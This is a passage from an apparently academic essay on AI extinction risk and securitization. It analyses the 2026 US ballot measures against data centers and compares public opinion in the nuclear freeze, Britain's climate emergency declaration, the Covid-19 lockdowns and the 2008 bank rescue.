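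The emergency order seems the most likely of these to become law, because it is part of a bill that mostly concerns audits and incident reports and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Few voters would notice the clause. As with existing national emergency laws, Congress would have given its formal support in advance, and a commerce secretary could later halt a company's work without asking Congress or the public again.

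## Data centers, where opposition did reach the ballot

Americans rarely told pollsters that AI was a priority, but in 2026 they voted heavily against the data centers it runs in. On 3 November, towns and counties in 10 states held 41 votes on data centers, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. Fear of extinction from AI led to nothing similar, although far more people held that fear than lived near a proposed data center.

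### What the towns decided

The first such referendum took place in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, as Katzenberger reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). Residents voted about two to one to require public approval before the city created large tax-incentive districts. Opponents of development won all five local votes that followed before November.

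In November, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026).

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | | |
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Ban on large data centers, or with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
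| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote required for certain developments | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| **Defeated** | | |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Ohio |
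| Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |

Ohio held 21 votes on data centers, in which 15 restrictions passed and six proposals that favored data centers failed. The Cato Institute incorrectly wrote that 21 restrictive measures passed there.

Alex Lundry, a pollster who tracked the results on election night, counted more measures than Ballotpedia. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reports that opponents won 46 of 47, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes. Those voters are a tiny part of the national electorate, and they live in places where someone cared enough to force a vote.

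Many of the measures are also milder than the headlines implied. The usual limit in Ohio was 25 megawatts of electricity, which excludes the largest facilities but still allows conventional ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval. According to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead.

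National polls suggest that location alone does not explain the landslides. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. But opposition is higher when the data centers are closer to home. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

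### Candidates who ran against data centers

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Senator Jon Husted of Ohio by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republican Senate campaign committee had called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

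Texas Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised her own moratorium, and won.

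Some evidence suggests that the issue helped Democrats. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports survey researchers' August poll of 1,000 adults. Of those who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, the advocacy group that published the poll, wants politicians to believe that the issue helps Democrats.

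It is much harder to show that data centers decided either race. Democrats won across the country, gaining at least 262 seats in state legislatures, and Brown and Hinojosa may have won because of the same national swing. Cato reports that 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 56% nationally. Months of advertising on the subject in those two states do not seem to have made voters there rate it higher.

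Question wording probably accounts for some of that 56%. The polling firm TrueDot split a national sample in half at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It began by asking the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, but comparing the two halves is a fair test of wording. An issue can still decide a close race by changing a small share of votes. Brown would have lost his five-point lead if about 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted.

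Recalls of local officials are clearer cases. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). At least 70% voted to remove each of them. Urbana voters recalled their mayor with 73% in favor. These votes fit Arnold's account of when legislators should worry, because residents could trace an unwelcome project to specific officials. A recall also removes most competing considerations, since voters didn't have to weigh the mayor's view of data centers against a rival's view of abortion.

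### What made action possible

Opponents of data centers had four advantages that people who fear extinction from AI almost entirely lack: a visible site, a harm they could feel, a local authority with the power to reject the project, and an election already scheduled.

Having a specific site mattered a great deal. In February the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data center campus, so residents knew which land was at stake. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to reverse the rezoning in November. Lundry found that the restricting side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project but only 51% in votes on procedures that did not mention data centers. The risk of extinction from AI is not tied to a site, because the system that might cause it may not exist yet and a company could train it in any of several buildings.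 Testing and licensing of AI are also procedures, so they might do worse on a ballot than in polls, though Lundry's average for procedures comes from only five small votes.

Opposition to data centers drew on rising electricity prices. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) reports that residential prices had risen more than 10% nationally since 2024 and more than 20% in Ohio, partly for reasons other than data centers, such as fuel costs and ageing equipment. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told reporters that residents raised utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Households worried about extinction from AI have no comparable expense to complain about, and if the warnings are right, the harm would come too late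 for anyone to vote on it.

Local authorities could also refuse data centers. Councils and townships control land use, so a vote against a project can stop it. Opponents failed when the law gave them no such power. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Sprigg Township in Ohio had no zoning and had to adopt it to gain any say over a planned project. The zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots. A town could also forbid companies to train advanced AI within its limits, but they would train it somewhere else. An effective ban would have to come from a national government, probably several, and the United States has no national referendum.

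Finally, the election was coming anyway, and getting a local question onto the ballot took relatively few people. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had listed by September came from citizens' petitions. Upper Sandusky's organizers handed in 301 signatures, but only 192 were valid and they needed 212. With hours left, they collected more and qualified with 229, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Lawyers working with the group Conserve Ohio had drafted the text for them, and other towns used similar wording. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution needed 413,487 signatures and did not reach the 2026 ballot. Campaigners worried about extinction could petition in states that allow it, but they would always need a statewide number of signatures, because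 a vote in one small town would not help them.

Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the industry won, had a site, a local authority and a scheduled vote. About three quarters of roughly 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. Construction of an Applied Digital data center had already begun, and the mayor and chamber of commerce campaigned against the rule. The visible cost in Harwood was the tax revenue the city might lose by restricting the data center. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026) quotes a councilman who feared that the company would detach its land from the city and take that revenue with it. The measure's organizer said that he would have voted no himself because of the wording on the ballot.

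### Survival, water and electricity bills

Most opponents did not say that AI threatened human survival, which they should have if these votes were another form of securitization. When the researchers published by Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. In TrueDot's survey, the most common reason was higher electricity bills, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid, at 15% each, and water use, at 13%. Jobs were not among the leading reasons in either survey.

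Lundry concludes from figures like TrueDot's that the election was about affordability. The open-ended answers support that less well, since people mentioned bills less often than the environment. Across the surveys, though, roughly one person in seven objected to AI itself. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale, which is close to what the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. Another warned that draining the local water reserves would be "catastrophic to our region". This is a kind of concern about survival, but it is limited to one region's water, and building elsewhere would address it.

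Refusing a building permit is also routine for local governments. Cato, which favors data centers, thinks communities should decide whether to allow them, even when they refuse. Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor of Connecticut, told WSHU that towns have a right to reject them under planning and zoning. A few measures went further. One in Kansas imposes a 10-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). This limits future officials, but it moves power from them to voters, whereas Wæver worried that emergencies let leaders escape voters' control.

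The argument that the votes reflected a deeper fear of AI relies mainly on evidence about people's attitudes. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. At the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills reported, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI shaped how people saw data centers, though he warned against dismissing their objections about power and water as irrational. Participants in Brent Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Hearing that the buildings also support GPS and Netflix did little to change their minds.

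Other evidence points to a familiar dispute over land. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% voted for restrictions, Black and Latino residents had spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the campaign in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

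Land-use concerns seem to explain more of the opposition than dislike of AI does. Many people who like AI do not want to live beside a data center, and most of the reasons opponents give would apply to any large, noisy plant that uses a lot of water. Dislike of AI probably adds to those objections, and it may help explain why Americans told Blue Rose Research in December 2025 that they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant. Even if dislike of AI explained most of the opposition, the fears that Persily and Buchanan described concern work, privacy and the power of technology companies. A politician who cited the local votes as consent to emergency measures against extinction would be attributing to voters a reason that few of them gave.

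### Moratoria beyond the town limits

Local restrictions have spread quickly. According to Truthout, more than 500 jurisdictions had adopted moratoriums or bans before the midterms. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, lists four more votes for December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

Statewide proposals have had a harder time. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt permits until November 2027 for data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, though at least 21 municipalities adopted similar limits, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Oregon has paused certain permits. Ohio's campaigners now hope to put their constitutional amendment to voters in 2027, and after the election they asked state lawmakers to consider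 a 12-month moratorium in the meantime. Amy Acton, the Democrat elected governor of Ohio, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign. In Texas, Hinojosa will have to make a pause work better than Abbott's, which required the state to shut down an automatic system to stop permits from going out.

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the local results by calling for a national ban. Trump wants more data centers, and days after the midterms he threatened to penalize American companies that build them overseas, so a ban would almost certainly need enough votes to override his veto. Mamo, the Democratic adviser, also doubts that local votes amount to a national mandate, because some places want the investment. New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers nationally, which suggests he may be right.

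A national moratorium on new data centers would matter for extinction risk because companies need enormous computing power to train advanced AI. Congress could slow the technology with the votes of people who care about water and electricity bills, without anyone having to accept the warnings of 2023. But that coalition might not last. Troy Jackson, the Democrat who ran for the Senate in Maine, wanted developers to pay for their own power, protect water quality and keep rates from rising. An industry group called Infrastructure for America responded to the November results with a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies. If companies kept promises like these, many opponents would have what they asked for, and AI development could continue as fast as before.

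## Public opinion in earlier emergencies and near-emergencies

No American government has imposed an emergency restriction on AI, so evidence of how much public opinion would matter must come from other issues. In the early 1980s most Americans wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in 2019 most Britons accepted that there was a climate emergency, but no extraordinary measure followed in either country. Governments did take extraordinary measures in the Covid-19 pandemic of 2020 and the American banking crisis of 2008, although the public backed the pandemic measures far more clearly than the banking measures.

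### The nuclear freeze, 1980–84

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how activists took the idea to town meetings, churches and trade unions. Ronald Reagan unintentionally helped them recruit by beginning a large arms build-up while members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

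On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, and the nuclear freeze campaign collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn ten states and dozens of cities and counties, home to about a third of the American electorate, held referendums on the freeze. It won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the local votes. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

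The campaign filled Central Park and won statewide votes even though few Americans considered the threat of war the country's most important problem. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* collects answers to the open question that Gallup still asks. In October 1982, weeks before most of the referendums, 3% named fear of war or international tensions, and 61% named unemployment.

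The share naming war rose to 14% a year later and 27% by January 1985, when the share naming unemployment had fallen to 20%. A separate series, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy*, showed a similar change, and the man presenting it said that worry about being vaporized depended on "whether your stomach is full or empty". Voters might also give AI a higher priority if household costs eased, though prices do not seem to be the only reason it ranks low.

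Support for the freeze was also softer than the polls suggest. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, cites an April 1982 poll with 74% in favour but doubts that this political support was deep. In a Newsweek poll that March, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had never heard of the campaign for one. Evangelical Christians backed it by about three to one, yet many of them also backed Reagan. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports one explanation, that people treated the question as hypothetical and thought a freeze would be wonderful if the Soviets agreed to it and allowed inspections, but didn't expect that to happen. People who tell pollsters they want a pause in AI may likewise be imagining one that China would keep.

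Congress responded mostly with symbolic votes. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, and passed another by 278 to 149 in May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called the second resolution non-binding and noted that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The week after the vote, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

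The Democrats then put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won by 525 electoral votes to 13. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984) reports exit polls in which 16% of voters had the freeze in mind, and two thirds of them chose the Democrat, Walter Mondale. The issue gave Mondale an advantage of at most about five percentage points among the whole electorate, since many of them would have voted for him anyway.

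The two superpowers never negotiated a freeze, and historians disagree about whether the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading in Europe and America, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also thinks the movement influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, often met its leaders and adopted some of their proposals.

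Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, also considers the movement effective and found memos in Reagan's presidential library that show how seriously his staff took it. One aide advised adopting the language of a freeze to win over its supporters. But a memo about defeating a movement is better evidence that officials feared it than that it changed policy.

Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, since it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Reagan had hoped to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign existed. Peterson says the White House saw the freeze mainly as an electoral problem. Officials tried to split Catholics from the campaign by stressing abortion, and in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield in space against Soviet missiles. This let him promise safety from nuclear war without stopping the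 build-up.

The timing supports Wittner better on Reagan's language than on the treaties. The large agreements came after Gorbachev took power, when the movement was already in decline, and Reagan might have negotiated with him anyway. They were also reached through ordinary diplomacy. Public pressure probably made arms control harder for Reagan to ignore, but it did not win the freeze that 72% of Americans said they wanted. Pressure on Washington alone could not have won it, because a freeze also needed Moscow's agreement. Sears found the same difficulty with threats to all of humanity.

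### Britain's climate emergency, 2019

On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared "an environment and climate emergency". The Scottish and Welsh legislatures and dozens of local councils had already done something similar, according to DeSmog's *UK Declares a Climate Emergency as Scientists Recommend Going 'Net-Zero' by 2050* (2019). The protest group Extinction Rebellion had made a declaration one of its main demands and blocked roads in London for about a week and a half in April.

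The public largely agreed. In the government's tracking survey that March, 80% were fairly or very concerned about climate change, and in an Opinium poll for Greenpeace that spring, more than six in ten accepted that there was a climate emergency. The environment was a higher priority for Britons then than AI is for Americans now. By June, about a quarter put it among the country's three most important issues in YouGov's tracking poll, far behind Brexit.

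Activists had therefore made a securitizing move, most of the public had accepted it, and the elected chamber had endorsed it, though this committed the government to very little. RNZ's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019) reports that the motion had no legal force and that MPs approved it without a vote. Michael Gove, the environment secretary, acknowledged an emergency but did not back the demand to declare one. DW's *British Parliament declares 'climate emergency'* (2019) reports that the opposition Labour Party proposed the motion under a procedure whose results governments usually ignore.

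The prime minister, Theresa May, had reportedly told Conservative MPs not to oppose the declaration, according to *Bipartisan UK Parliament declares a climate emergency* on the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration. Letting it pass carried little political risk, whereas a recorded vote against it would have given Labour something to use in the next election.

The motion asked ministers for proposals within six months. The largest change came sooner, in June, when the government raised Britain's legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. The government's official climate advisers had recommended this target the day after the declaration, in a report they had been preparing for months, so the declaration explains little of the change. Net zero is a very demanding goal, but the deadline was 31 years away, and ministers set the target through a routine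 amendment to a 2008 law, which both houses approved. The government did not ration fuel or flights or use emergency powers.

Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline.

In both countries legislators formally approved a description of the problem, but an extraordinary measure must itself be formally approved. Similarly, a resolution in Congress calling AI a threat to human survival would not authorize anyone to halt a training run. Campaigners might still want one, since members who had voted for it would find it awkward to dismiss the danger later. The British declaration may have had some effect of that kind, but that effect is hard to separate from those of the protests, the advisers' report and a run of hot summers.

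### Covid-19 lockdowns, 2020

In the spring of 2020, the public agreed that the coronavirus was a threat and made it their top concern. Gallup found that 13% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem in March and 45% in April. Mentions of AI have never jumped like that. A Pew Research Center survey of 19–24 March found that 71% thought it necessary to close most businesses. In Britain, 93% supported the lockdown in a YouGov poll taken the day after Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced it.

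The British figure and much of the support for the invasion of Iraq came after the decisions were made, so some of that support may reflect a wish to back the government in a crisis. But people's behaviour is better evidence than their survey answers. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses on either side of state and county borders, where the legal restrictions differed. Visits to businesses fell by about 60%, and they attributed only 7 percentage points of the fall to the orders. Most of the rest came from people choosing to stay at home, often before anyone told them to.

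Organized pressure mattered less for lockdowns than it had for the freeze. Some scientists publicly urged the British government to act faster, and parents petitioned for schools to close, but no mass movement demanded lockdowns. The best-known demonstrations that April, in Michigan and other American states, opposed them.

The measures broke normal limits by any definition that securitization scholars use. In England, the health secretary used a 1984 public health law on 26 March to make it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse, and the Commons did not debate the rule until May. Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers many other powers, within a week of its introduction. In the United States, President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, but governors issued the stay-at-home orders, starting with California on 19 March. By mid-April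 about 40 states had them, mostly under older state emergency and health laws.

Legislatures had formally approved emergency measures for epidemics decades earlier, so officials only had to decide that COVID-19 qualified. That decision was easier because the public was already frightened and largely cooperative. Some American courts later limited these measures. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, struck down the state's extended stay-at-home order in May 2020.

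It is harder to say how much the polls influenced the decision to lock down. A government facing full hospitals might have ordered a lockdown with 50% support, and China imposed one in Wuhan in January 2020 without consulting voters. Public agreement mattered more to whether lockdowns worked, because the police could not have kept millions of unwilling people indoors for weeks.

### The bank rescue, 2008

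The American bank rescue is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that emergency measures need a willing public. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Three days later the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, warned congressional leaders that the financial system could collapse within days. Paulson then asked for authority to spend up to $700 billion on the banks' bad mortgage assets. His first draft was three pages long and would have barred any court or agency from reviewing his decisions.

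The public was paying close attention, and in that November's exit poll 63% of voters called the economy the country's most important issue. Opinion on the rescue depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Pew described the government as investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, 57% said it was doing the right thing and 30% disagreed. When a Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll asked the same month about using taxpayers' money to bail out private companies, 31% thought the government should and 55% thought it should not. An ABC News/Washington Post poll with more neutral wording found opinion almost evenly split.

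The people who contacted Congress were much less divided, and their calls and emails heavily opposed the bill. Business groups lobbied for it. On 29 September the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Of the 38 members whom the polling analyst Nate Silver counted as being in close races for re-election, 8 voted for the bill and 30 against. The other members split 197 for and 198 against. The members most at risk of losing their seats evidently thought that voters would punish them for supporting the bill.

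The Dow Jones index fell sharply that afternoon, losing 778 points. Two days later the Senate passed a revised bill by 74 to 25, with a higher limit on deposit insurance and a package of tax breaks. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171, after nearly 60 members switched to yes. Some of them wanted the additions, and others had seen what the first vote did to the markets and to their constituents' savings.

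Congress had removed Paulson's ban on review, added oversight bodies, and released the money in stages. But the process was very fast, and the measure was still extraordinary because the law left the Treasury wide discretion. Within two weeks of the vote, Paulson had switched from buying bad assets to buying shares in the banks, which few voters or legislators had expected. Public consent to the rescue as he first described it would not have covered the new plan.

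Voters could punish the legislators afterwards, and some did. Republican activists in Utah refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett in 2010, partly because he had voted for the rescue, but by then the government had spent much of the money.

Nobody in 2008 claimed that the country would cease to exist, so a strict reader of the Copenhagen School might not count this as securitization, but it does meet Floyd's conditions.

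### What four cases can establish

| Case | Public agreement | Priority | Organized pressure | Acceptance by officials | Extraordinary measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, United States, 1980–84 | 72% for a freeze in 1983 | Low at first: 3% named war in October 1982, 14% a year later | Very strong in favour | House passed a non-binding resolution; president and Senate opposed a freeze | None |
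| Climate emergency, Britain, 2019 | 80% concerned; over six in ten accepted the label | Moderate: about a quarter put the environment in their top three | Strong in favour, from a fairly small group | Commons accepted the label; ministers treated it as a matter for ordinary policy | None |
| Covid-19 lockdowns, United States and Britain, 2020 | 71% for closing most businesses; 93% for Britain's lockdown | Very high: 45% of Americans named the virus in April | Little in favour, some against | Ministers and most governors | Yes, largely under existing laws |
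| Bank rescue, United States, 2008 | 31% to 57%, depending on the question | Very high for the economy | Callers against, business groups in favour | President, Treasury and Federal Reserve; the House only on its second vote | Yes, under a new law |

The freeze had broad agreement and mass mobilization, but no extraordinary measure followed. The British declaration had broad agreement and a parliament's acceptance of the word "emergency", and again none followed. In each case, the single example is enough to show that the combination is not sufficient.

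If a measure was adopted without a particular condition, that condition was not necessary. The bank rescue went ahead without clear majority support and despite opposition from the people who were most active. Britain likewise went to war in Iraq with a divided public. The lockdowns went ahead without a campaign in their favour.

High priority accompanied both of the extraordinary measures, but two cases cannot show that it is necessary. Officials also accepted the threat in both, which is to be expected, since officials are the people who take such measures. Four chosen cases also cannot give odds. An equally valid selection, including cases such as the response to the attacks of September 2001 or the failure to act on an earlier financial warning, could produce a different tally. General research on opinion and policy covers hundreds of issues, so it is a better guide to how often governments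 follow the public, though almost none of those issues were emergencies.

None of the four cases combined broad public agreement, very low priority among voters, and officials who wanted to act. A president or commerce secretary might cite polls about AI to justify an emergency order under those three conditions, so the outcome has to be inferred from cases that lacked at least one of them.

### How AI differs from each

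Public concern about AI differs from the nuclear freeze movement mainly in how organized it is. In polls on both issues, large majorities favour caution but few people rank the danger as their top concern. The freeze campaign gathered more than 2.3 million American signatures on paper and put its proposal to a vote among about a third of the electorate. The 2025 statement against superintelligence has drawn a small fraction of that number of signatures online, and Americans have cast no comparable votes on AI. The freeze campaign still did not achieve its goal, so a less organized public is unlikely to achieve a pause on AI by its own efforts.

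When Parliament declared a climate emergency, Britain already had a climate law with a numerical target, an expert committee to recommend changes to it, and ministers used to answering for the results. The declaration could influence that system, or at least coincide with a stronger target. The United States has no such law for AI, and experts have not agreed on a numerical measure of safety. An American declaration of an AI emergency would therefore be even less likely than the British one to lead to a particular policy.

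People could see Covid-19 coming and change their behaviour to avoid it, and within weeks they knew someone who was ill. People who fear extinction from AI may not see it coming and can do little to protect themselves. Governments also imposed lockdowns under laws written for epidemics, whereas a president who used existing emergency statutes to stop AI training would be applying them to something legislators had not considered.

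The 2008 bank rescue is the closest precedent for an emergency measure on AI that most people had not asked for. The main difference is the position of officials and industry. In 2008 the president, the Treasury and the central bank all made the same case for the rescue at the same time, and the fall in the stock market when the House voted no seemed to confirm it. The banks also wanted the money. After the AI incidents of 2026, the president chose a voluntary accord, and nothing could show legislators as quickly as a falling stock index that they had been wrong to wait. An emergency halt would also impose costs on the industry at the centre of the danger.
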